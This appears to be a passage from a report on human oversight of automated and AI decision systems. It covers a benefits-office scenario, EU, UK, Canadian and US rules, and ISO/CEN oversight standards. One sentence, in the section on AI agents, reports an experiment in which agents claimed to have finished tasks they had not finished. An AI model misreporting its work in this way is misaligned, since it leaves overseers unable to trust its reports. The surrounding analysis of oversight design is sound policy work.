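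*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) turned three of these into questions for 24 drivers in a simulator. The car drove at a fixed speed and helped to steer. In every automated trial it headed for a motorcycle without warning, and the driver had to prevent a crash. In one mode, driver and automation turned the wheel together. In the other, the automation gave way as soon as the driver applied enough force. After each trial, the drivers answered on a scale from 1 to 10 questions such as whether they had sufficient control and felt responsible.

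The researchers predicted 15 links between these ratings and how people drove, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. This result (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for 15 comparisons. Drivers also reacted later in trials where they felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted, but that result (p = 0.014) would not. Complacency is a possible explanation, although it fits poorly with the finding that shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control.

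The car was following a pre-recorded path and could not understand anyone. George and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as preliminary evidence for a method, since their participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from one university. The study is a useful warning for offices that might survey their reviewers and report that the reviewers feel in control. An office could check control more directly by correcting the error in a flagged claim and seeing whether the flag disappears, or by asking its head, without notice, how many flags are wrong and who is responsible for them.

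### A clerk with two minutes

If the benefits office cut the time for each flag from 36 minutes to two, checking the 1,000 monthly flags would take about 33 hours instead of 600, and the clerk could still override any of them. Operators of military systems face similar conditions. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* argues that merely having an operator in the "kill chain" is too loose a requirement, because operators have limited information and little time, and tend to accept passively what a machine proposes.

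If the clerk approves nearly everything, the outcome no longer depends on whether the claim is correct, and the system fails to track the reasons the benefit exists. That does not make the clerk responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that operators should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers must make such checks possible. If the clerk reported that two minutes were too few and the manager changed nothing, responsibility traces back to the manager. The manager may even fully meet the tracing condition by knowing exactly what the shortcut does to claimants.

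### A minister who ignores the law

A minister who wants to reduce spending orders the benefits office to hold payments on every claim the system flags, knowing that this is illegal. The system does exactly what the minister wants. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. By the same reasoning, the minister controls the benefits system.

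Veluwenkamp's view suggests that the minister is not in control, since the wish to save money illegally is a motive and not a good reason. Saying that the minister is in control seems more useful, because it makes clear who is to blame. But it also means that a system can be under meaningful human control and still be unlawful, so an office that has shown such control has not shown that the system is lawful.

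### An agent that acts too fast to read

AI agents make the human reviewer's job harder still. An agent in a benefits office might answer messages, request documents and close incomplete claims, taking thousands of small steps in an hour. The office loses the speed it bought the agent for if a person approves every step, but a person who reads only the monthly totals may discover harm after it has happened.

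Baum and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, such as a full calendar. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The professor would never have agreed to this pattern, but could not see it in any single refusal.

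They propose that people exercise much of their control before the agent acts. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the values it should weigh where no rule applies, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a human. The agent works within this agenda. Afterwards the person looks for patterns across many of its actions and revises the agenda. In the benefits office, an agenda might let the agent close a claim for missing documents only after two attempts to reach the claimant, and require it to hand over any case in which the claimant mentions an illness.

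Managers have long controlled their staff in a similar way, but employees absorb an organisation's values through training and conversation, and can say whether they have understood them. People have to spell these values out for an agent. The agent's behaviour also has to change when the agenda changes, or else the agenda only states intentions. A person who writes a poor agenda or skips the inspection is at fault, but the provider is responsible if the software fails to turn a good agenda into behaviour. Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, and conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses of agents that cannot meet these requirements.

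The account is a philosophical proposal and includes no experiment showing that such agendas work. The paper says the account can be compatible with the human oversight that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, but acknowledges that agendas and inspection records can create an appearance of control where there is little. The account also covers only a single person supervising agents and excludes cases in which an institution is in charge, which include most government uses. In a benefits office, a legislature sets the purposes, managers set the limits, and caseworkers see the results, so someone would first have to work out who writes the agenda and who answers for which part of it.

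### What governments say about control

Governments often use much looser language. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not set one level for all weapons. Judgment is also a weaker requirement than control, because a commander can exercise judgment in launching a weapon and then have no way to stop it.

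In November 2026, after Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. A person could meet the requirement to be involved in every military decision just by pressing a button. The limit on autonomy applies only to major actions, which the sentence does not define.

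China's account of the two presidents' earlier talks, in September, used the phrase "always under human control", as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. The phrase sounds stricter than Bessent's "involved", but it does not specify which humans must have control, or when. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement Bessent described would work. Until they do, outsiders have nothing specific to check either country's weapons against.

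## What laws require of human reviewers

Laws on decisions about individual people are more precise than these statements, but they give the human reviewer different roles. EU data protection law bans some automated decisions, but the ban doesn't apply if a human reviewer really decides the case. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, among other duties. Canada's federal government requires more human involvement as the possible harm grows, and US federal agencies must oversee the uses they classify as high-impact. The rules are easiest to compare by what the reviewer must be able to do, who must ensure it, and what evidence would show a breach.

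### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions about an individual that are based solely on automated processing and have legal effects or significantly affect the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never object (Bristows, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

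The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office would normally need such a law, because claimants who depend on the money cannot easily refuse consent.

In 2018 guidance, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, so an office cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the computer proposes. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidance is influential but not binding, and it does not specify how long a review must take or how often reviewers should disagree with the system.

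The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling after the German credit agency involved, extended Article 22 to some scores. After a lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ, SCHUFA disclosed OQ's score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the two main reasons. A poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in the law's protection, because the bank would have been the only decision-maker although only SCHUFA knew how the score was calculated.

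The ruling did not set a percentage for "strongly". As Verfassungsblog notes, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. In another case, the parties would have to prove how the decision-makers behaved, and the best evidence would be records of how often their decisions followed the score.

The ruling is most useful where one organisation calculates the score and another acts on it. An office that does both is already responsible for the final decision under Article 22, so the dispute would be about whether its reviewer was really involved.

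### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

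The new wording puts into statute roughly what the EU authorities had said in guidance. The larger change is that an organisation may now make most kinds of significant decision automatically, even if they fail the test, provided that it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British office with a meaningless review of housing claims might comply by offering a proper review on request, whereas a French one would also need a law that authorised the automation. For sickness benefits, which involve health records, the British office would need legal authority too.

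The Department for Work and Pensions hides its model's output from the employees who decide on advances, which would help it meet this test. This removes one common reason to doubt that the employees decide for themselves, although they may still lack enough time or information.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers every high-risk AI system, whether or not a person makes the final decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces Article 14 in full.

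Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Accepting every flag from a fraud model unread, as a busy office might, is a foreseeable misuse, so the provider cannot assume ideal reviewers.

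Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system (such as an override button), identify measures for the deployer to carry out (such as a daily limit on the number of files each reviewer handles), or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable the people overseeing it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

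- **(a) Understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies.** A reviewer at the benefits office should know that only 30% of flags are right, and should be able to notice if the model suddenly flags twice as many claims.
- **(b) Remain aware of automation bias.** This is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.
- **(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A risk score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that the claim has an 80% chance of containing an error.
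- **(d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.** The reviewer must be able to pay a claimant despite the flag.
- **(e) Intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.** For a benefits office, someone has to decide what "safe" means. If the whole process stops, nobody gets paid, and if only the flagging stops, faulty claims go through.

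Ability (d) is hard to apply to decisions that nobody can undo. The In Principle article *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis by a Polish law firm, points out that an absolute duty to make outputs reversible would ban many systems. Under its interpretation, the paragraph offers alternatives, so if a decision is irreversible, someone must be able to stop it before it takes effect. Its example is software that monitors several thousand students during an exam and can expel those it flags for suspected cheating. An expelled student loses the chance to take the exam, so a person would have to examine each case first.

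If a decision can be reversed, In Principle considers it acceptable to review only some cases afterwards, such as those that people challenge, ideally along with a regular sample. On this reading, the AI Act does not generally require a human in the loop. A benefits office's decisions are only partly reversible. The office can pay a wrongly withheld benefit later, but a late payment does not help a tenant who has already been evicted. This is a good reason to review a decision to withhold a benefit before it takes effect, even if the law might allow the office to wait for a complaint.

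Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which identifies people without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Breaches are easier to prove than most because an inspector can check whether two people recorded their conclusions before anyone acted.

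But the rule has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. It does not apply in these fields if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A national legislature can therefore create the exception, but an authority cannot grant it to itself.

### Duties of the office that uses the system

Article 14 mainly addresses providers. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources. If the benefits office built its own model, it would have both sets of duties.

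The law is unclear on whether a deployer must oversee the system at all. *In Principle* notes that no provision directly says that it must. Read literally, Article 26 might determine only who oversees the system if the deployer chooses to have oversight. *In Principle* rejects this reading because the instructions that deployers must follow have to describe the oversight measures, and because the recitals treat oversight as a condition of safety. That seems right, since requiring providers to build in oversight measures would not achieve the law's purpose if deployers could ignore them.

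The Act's requirement of "support" may matter most in practice, because a reviewer can be competent, trained and entitled to override any flag, and still have only two minutes for each file. The Act does not set a minimum time per file, but an inspector could use staffing records to show that the office did not provide the necessary support.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. Article 26's requirement for trained overseers is separate from this general duty.

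### Adding a person does not remove the risk label

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that an office cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement does not change. The oversight requirement follows from the high-risk classification, so meeting it cannot exempt a system from that classification.

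Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, writes that under the draft a system remains high-risk if its reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. That follows from the draft but is narrower than it, since the draft also keeps a system in the high-risk class when the reviewer can overturn the output and often does.

A provider can still claim an exemption for a system that does only certain limited tasks, such as sorting documents. How people use the system can help show that its task is limited. But systems that profile people never qualify. A model that uses personal data to predict whose claim contains an error almost certainly profiles people, and the Commission lists flagging benefit applications as high-risk in any case.

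One of the exemptions shows what the Commission expects of a good review. It covers systems that compare completed human decisions with earlier ones and point out discrepancies, provided nobody changes a decision without "proper human review". The draft says this review should be "meaningful and comprehensive" and should consider both the system's result and everything the original official took into account. An office could reasonably use the same standard for its flags, although the Commission has not applied it to them.

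The guidelines were still a draft when the consultation closed in July 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that they were due to be finalised by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The delay to 2027 and beyond

The rules for high-risk systems in fields such as benefits, credit and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the rules now apply from 2 August 2028.

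The amending regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the changes. The European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a critic of the Act's demands on high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mainly bought time.

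Public authorities may have even longer to comply. In the draft guidelines, the European Commission explains that the Act generally exempts systems already in use before the rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such changes, but not until 2 August 2030. Article 14 may therefore not protect a claimant whom an older system flags in 2028. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so for now it is more useful to people in the EU who want to challenge an automated refusal.

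### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments and covers systems that help officials decide as well as those that decide by themselves. Each system is assigned one of four impact levels based on a questionnaire. Effects at level I are small and typically brief and reversible. They are moderate and likely reversible at level II, serious and hard to reverse at level III, and very serious and irreversible at level IV.

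At levels I and II, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must take part at defined points in the process and make the final decision. The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for compliance, and the department must tell people how to challenge a decision.

This is clearer than the EU's "appropriate and proportionate", but whether a human must decide depends on the level, and the same model's level can depend on which consequences someone has in mind when filling in the form. If the benefits office saw a hold as a few weeks' delay that it could make up for, it might arrive at level II, where no human has to decide. If it counted the evictions that delays can cause, it might arrive at level III, where one does.

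### US rules for federal agencies

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to put minimum practices in place for high-impact AI. Agencies must train the people who operate the system to interpret its output, provide suitable human oversight and intervention, and, where appropriate, give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the AI or obtain a waiver from its own chief AI officer. The memorandum does not cover private lenders or most state benefits offices.

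Under the memorandum, an output can be the "principal basis" for a decision, which makes the use high-impact, whether or not a human oversees the decision. The European Commission takes a similar position. However, the Office of Personnel Management exempts outputs that an official independently reviews, so human review can still affect whether a use counts as high-impact.

The exemption makes sense if the independent review really happens. But the agency judges this itself, and if it concludes that its reviewers are independent, it no longer has to follow the practices meant to keep them independent, such as training. Under the EU approach, the office would have to provide the training either way.

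### A reviewer who clears almost nothing

Suppose the benefits office refuses flagged claims unless a reviewer clears them. If reviewers clear 20 of the month's 1,000 flagged claims, the office refuses the other 980. Only 300 of the 1,000 contain an error, so at least 680 of the refused claims were correct.

The low clearance rate counts as evidence only in comparison with the share of flags that turn out to be wrong when someone independent rechecks the files. If a better model had flagged only 20 correct claims, clearing 20 would have been right, but here the reviewers should have cleared about 700.

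| Rules | What the reviewer must be able to do | Who must ensure it | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Consider the whole file and change the outcome | The office, or an outside body whose score it follows | Refusals nearly always follow flags, and no law authorises automation |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Take a meaningful part in the decision | The office | The review is a formality, and the office offers no proper review on request |
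| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand, interpret, override and stop the system | The provider through design, the office through staffing | The software has no override, or reviewers lack training, authority or support |
| Canada's directive | Make the final decision at levels III and IV | The senior official in charge | Software issues a level III refusal by itself |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Interpret the output and intervene | The agency | A high-impact use has no trained overseers and no waiver |

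The 980 refusals are probably automated decisions under the GDPR. The reviewers have the authority to change the outcome, but in 98% of cases they do not, even though most of the flags are wrong. This looks much like the "almost all cases" of the SCHUFA ruling. The office could try to show that its reviewers study every file and agree with the model, but it would then have to explain why they refused 680 correct claims after studying them.

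A British court or regulator would probably also find no meaningful human involvement, but the office could continue if it offered the required safeguards and did not rely on sensitive data. In the United States, a federal office could hardly describe these reviews as independent, so the use would count as high-impact.

The AI Act classifies the system as high-risk regardless of what the reviewers do, so the 20 clearances matter only as evidence. They suggest that the reviewers do not understand the model's limits or lack the time to act on them, but an authority would still have to identify the duty that the provider or the office had failed to perform. Canada's directive is the easiest to satisfy formally, because a human made the final decision in every case.

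None of this helps with the 9,000 claims that the reviewers never see. If the office pays them automatically, those payments are also decisions with legal effects, and Article 22 is not expressly limited to unfavourable decisions. Most claimants will not complain about being paid, but a claimant who is paid too little because the model missed an error has also received a decision that no human reviewed.

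### Can a law require people to be aware of their own bias?

Article 14(4)(b) is unusual because it concerns a reviewer's state of mind. It is harder for an inspector to test whether someone "remains aware" of a tendency to trust the machine too much than to test whether an override button works. Langer and colleagues point out that no standard has been agreed for judging when an overseer recognises automation bias or when oversight is "effective". Without one, they warn, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if the organisation justifies it afterwards.

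Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that someone has told the reviewers about automation bias. This costs little, but a reviewer can complete the training and still accept everything the system flags. In an empirical test, reviewers work with the system for a set time while researchers observe whether they notice and correct its mistakes. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes expertise and money. The results also may not carry over to another office, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after updates or staff changes. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using empirical tests where a checklist is inconclusive.

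Bauer is more pessimistic about regulators. In Bauer's view, they can see that an office appointed and trained a reviewer, but not whether the reviewer is able to override the system, an ability that fades when the system is usually right. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer proposes instead that providers promise to pay if the human safeguard fails, since a provider with poor reviewers could not afford to promise much. The argument rests on a formal model of commercial contracts, and Bauer runs a compliance firm. The proposal is also a poor fit for a benefits office, because claimants do not negotiate a contract with it and cannot choose a rival that makes a better promise.

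The Act obliges the provider to supply the system in a way that enables reviewers to remain aware, and an inspector can check whether the provider has done so. A provider that hid the 30% precision figure, or displayed every flag as "error detected", would have failed in this duty, whatever any particular reviewer was thinking. The Act does not make it an offence for a reviewer to be biased, so the objection that nobody can verify awareness is partly a misreading.

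A stronger objection is that reviewers may know that people trust computers too much and still do so themselves when they are tired. A provider could then comply fully with 14(4)(b) without preventing any wrong refusals. The general requirement in 14(1), that people can oversee the system "effectively", is a better basis for enforcement, because an authority could ask how many of the 700 wrong flags the reviewers clear. The Act does not specify how many would be enough.

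## How technical standards specify human oversight

The AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, and it relies on technical standards for the detail. A technical standard is a document that sets out terms, requirements or test methods agreed by experts for a type of product or process. A standard for benefits software might specify what happens when someone presses "stop" and how to test that the stop function works. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

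The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish AI standards for worldwide use. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC write standards for 34 countries, including the United Kingdom. The two organizations set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts apply to take part through their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or BSI in Britain.

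### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally contained only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The AI Act uses the same method. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission describes the steps:

1. The Commission asks the standards bodies to write standards that cover particular legal requirements. It first did so for AI in 2023 and revised the request in 2025.
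2. JTC 21 writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not vote.
3. The national bodies hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on a draft, and then vote on the final text.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The last step turns the document into a harmonised standard with legal effect. An annex lists which clauses correspond to which parts of the law. A provider who follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. According to the European Commission, this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. If the benefits office followed the standard, an inspector would have to show that its stop function doesn't satisfy Article 14, instead of the office having to show that it does.

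The presumption has limits. The Commission requested standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, but all of them concern AI systems and their providers, and none covers the deployer's duty to give reviewers enough support. Its checklist for assessing standards also calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's competence or resources. Such a standard can readily specify a stop button but is poorly suited to setting how many reviewers an office employs. An office that gave reviewers two minutes per file could still break Article 26, even if its software was flawless and met the standard.

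### Controllability in TS 8200

The most detailed published vocabulary for stopping and taking over an AI system comes from ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), known as TS 8200. It defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in how a system works. A system can achieve it under two conditions:

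- The system shows its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- The system accepts and carries out the controller's instructions, which move it from one state to another.

The detailed clauses are in the full text, which ISO/IEC sells for 159 Swiss francs, but the free preview explains the main ideas. To compare the benefits office with something much faster, suppose a city runs a driverless bus at 36 km/h, or 10 metres a second, and a control-room operator can take over by radio.

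A **state** is a stage of operation, such as "running" or "halted". TS 8200 recommends states that matter to the organisation's work, last long enough to test, are visible to qualified people and can be entered through defined operations. The benefits office might define "flagging at the agreed threshold" and "flagging suspended". It could also display the number of flags per working day, which should be about 50. From this, staff would notice a jump to 100, but not if the model began to flag the wrong 50 people. The bus operator needs to see speed, position and obstacles almost instantly, because the bus travels 100 metres in ten seconds.

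Moving the system to another state helps only if the new state is better. TS 8200 defines a **safe state** as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The bus is usually in a safe state when it is standing still, but not if it has stopped on a level crossing. The benefits office has no safe state, because stopping everything leaves claimants unpaid and stopping only the flagging lets faulty claims through. While the model is off, reviewers could check 1,000 random claims a month, but those would contain only about 50 errors, compared with 300 in the flagged claims. The office therefore has to choose the least harmful state in advance.

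A system is in an "out of control state" if it cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. The bus enters this state when the radio link fails, so it needs a way to stop by itself. The office could have the same problem if a supplier hosted the model and the server did not carry out the command to stop flagging.

**Transferring control** means handing over control points, the physical switches or software functions in an interface that let someone act. The transfer itself does not change what the system is doing. For example, if the operator of an automated bus moving at 10 metres per second needs five seconds to look at the screen and understand the situation, the bus travels 50 metres before the operator acts. Braking at a typical firm rate takes another 10 metres. The operator therefore cannot prevent a collision with a pedestrian who steps out 40 metres ahead, so the bus must brake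 automatically.

The benefits office has plenty of time for a transfer but too few reviewers. If it switched off the model and had them check every claim, they would have 600 hours for 10,000 claims, or 3.6 minutes per claim instead of 36.

TS 8200 counts both the resources that control uses and its outside effects as the **cost of control**. For the office, this includes the reviewers' 600 hours and the delay for the 700 people whose correct claims they check. For the bus, it includes the operator's wages and sudden stops that throw passengers forward. An organisation that counted only its own staff time would underestimate the cost in both cases.

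**Uncertainty** during a transfer can affect both the system and the person. The bus may not register that the operator has taken the wheel, or the operator may believe that the software is still steering, so both or neither may briefly be in charge. TS 8200 allows the handover to include a confirmation, which would reduce this risk. In the office, staff might be unsure about claims that the model flagged just before someone switched it off. If they assume that the switch released those payments but the software still holds them, the claimants wait while nobody works on their files.

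TS 8200 also covers checking that control works. **Verification** establishes that the controls meet their specification, and **validation** establishes that they serve their intended use. The headings in the paid part include functional and non-functional tests and retrospective validation. The office could verify its stop function by switching off a test copy of the model, submitting claims and confirming that no flags appear. It could then repeat the test under the load of a busy Monday. To validate the function, it would need to find out whether a stop gets people their money on time, for example from the records of earlier stops. The city could verify the bus's brakes on a test track, but it would learn little there about whether an operator still reacts in five seconds after watching a screen for six hours.

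ISO and IEC call controllability a "technical prerequisite" of human oversight, and their definition in TS 8200 requires less than meaningful human control does. A controller may be a human or "another external agent", so a separate program that halts a bus would count. A benefits system would also count as controllable even if its reviewers never used the controls. TS 8200 can help an office find out whether a person could intervene, but the office also needs evidence that its staff intervene when they should.

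### Guidance on oversight in ISO/IEC 42105

The international draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), comes closer to this. It extends TS 8200 to "human control and monitoring" throughout a system's life and applies to all types of organisation. Because it offers guidance, an office could use it to design its reviews, but an inspector would find it harder to use as a pass-or-fail test of the office.

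National bodies began a 12-week ballot on the draft in November 2025. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a status sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, Portail Qualité, still listed the draft as under development in July 2026.

Even a finished international standard does not automatically count under EU law. The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and found it unsuitable for the AI Act's rules on quality management because it treats "risk" differently than the Act does and has a different aim. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may indicate to the benefits office that a supplier is well managed, but it gives the supplier no presumption of conformity with the Act.

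### The European draft on human oversight

JTC 21 is therefore writing its own standard for Article 14, prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). In early 2026 the committee still planned to cover oversight, logging and transparency in one document, but it later split them up. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists 7 August 2026 as the draft's publication date in Germany and 7 October as the end of the enquiry there. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the draft contains requirements and guidance, and is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service.

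BSI let people read and comment on the draft during the enquiry. DIN sells the draft from €105.20 and makes only its table of contents available for free. The headings show which problems the drafters thought needed a clause, but not what a provider would have to do about them.

The draft places oversight within risk management, with clauses on identifying "risk scenarios" and on the "reaction timeframe". For the benefits office, an obvious scenario is that the model flags a correct claim, the office holds the payment and the claimant cannot pay the rent. The time to react runs from the flag to the day the rent is due. For the bus, it is a few seconds. Starting from the harm makes sense, because a three-day review may be quick enough for one claimant and too slow for another.

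The draft then groups oversight measures into three categories. The benefits office could use all of them:

| Category in the draft | A possible use in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Each month, staff recheck a sample of the 9,000 claims that the model passed |
| Alert-triggered intervention | A manager investigates when daily flags rise from 50 to 100 |
| Continuous monitoring | Someone watches the system while it scores claims and can suspend it |

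The examples are illustrations, since the table of contents does not specify when a provider must choose each category. Retrospective review takes few resources and would find some of the 200 errors the model misses, but it cannot undo an eviction. Continuous monitoring could stop a fault early, but the person watching would see totals rather than individual injustices.

Another clause deals with the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". It evidently covers systems that act too fast for anyone to step in, such as the bus when a pedestrian appears 40 metres ahead. Its heading does not show whether such a system can still satisfy Article 14, or what could substitute for a human reaction. These are among the most important questions the draft has to answer.

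The next clause covers "overload and conflict". A reviewer with two minutes per file is overloaded, for example. A provider could measure how long a proper review takes and put the figure in the instructions, which the deployer must follow. The draft also has clauses on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits on the risk that may remain. If those limits are strict enough, these clauses could stop a provider from building a poor system and relying on the deployer's staff to catch its mistakes.

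Two clauses cover automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The separate testing clause is an advance on Article 14, which mentions only awareness. But both clauses and the next subject begin on page 21, so the two clauses together fill less than a page. That could be enough for a strict requirement, but it leaves little room for a test method with sample sizes and pass marks. Remote biometric identification gets about two pages, including clauses on the independence and competence of the people who check a match.

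The draft also has separate clauses for the functions "disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition", which correspond to the abilities in Article 14(4). In ordinary usage, a benefits reviewer disregards a flag by deciding the claim as if the flag did not exist, overrides it by releasing the payment before the hold takes effect, and reverses it by paying a claim the office has already refused. Separate clauses make sense because software can support one function without another. A system might let reviewers release a payment but not withdraw the fraud marker it has already sent to other agencies.

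### Related standards and their status

Providers need other measures besides oversight, and other documents cover them. The draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), sets out how providers identify, evaluate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. EN 18286 covers the quality management system, meaning the provider's internal procedures for complying with the AI Act from design to monitoring in use.

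The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a free, voluntary guide organised around governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Following it does not create a presumption of compliance with EU law.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Published in April 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft, still in development in July 2026 |
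| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight under the AI Act | Draft, German enquiry ended in October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management under the AI Act | Draft of May 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Approved in June 2026 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risk management in general | Published in 2023, with a supplement on generative AI in 2024 |

The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the public enquiry on EN 18286 ended in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. The committee revised the standard, and the national bodies approved it in a vote that closed on 11 June. CEN's June catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 4 August as the publication date but still marks the standard as "Not Harmonized". Publication alone does not give providers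 a presumption of conformity, because the Commission must first assess and cite the standard.

EN 18286 took about four and a half months from the end of its enquiry to the end of the final vote. At the same pace, the vote on the oversight standard would end in late February 2027, about nine months before the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December. In those nine months, the Commission would have to assess and cite the standard, and providers would have to adapt their systems. This is possible but leaves little time to recover from another failed enquiry. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

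The Commission told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps if the standards were late or inadequate. At that point it did not plan to write its own "common specifications", which the AI Act allows as a substitute for standards, but it would reconsider if it judged the finished standards inadequate.

### Should standards bodies settle questions of rights?

Standards bodies have long experience with questions such as how much weight a lift cable must carry. The AI Act also involves them in protecting people from discrimination and wrongful refusals. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had let this work proceed without enough transparency, openness and accountability.

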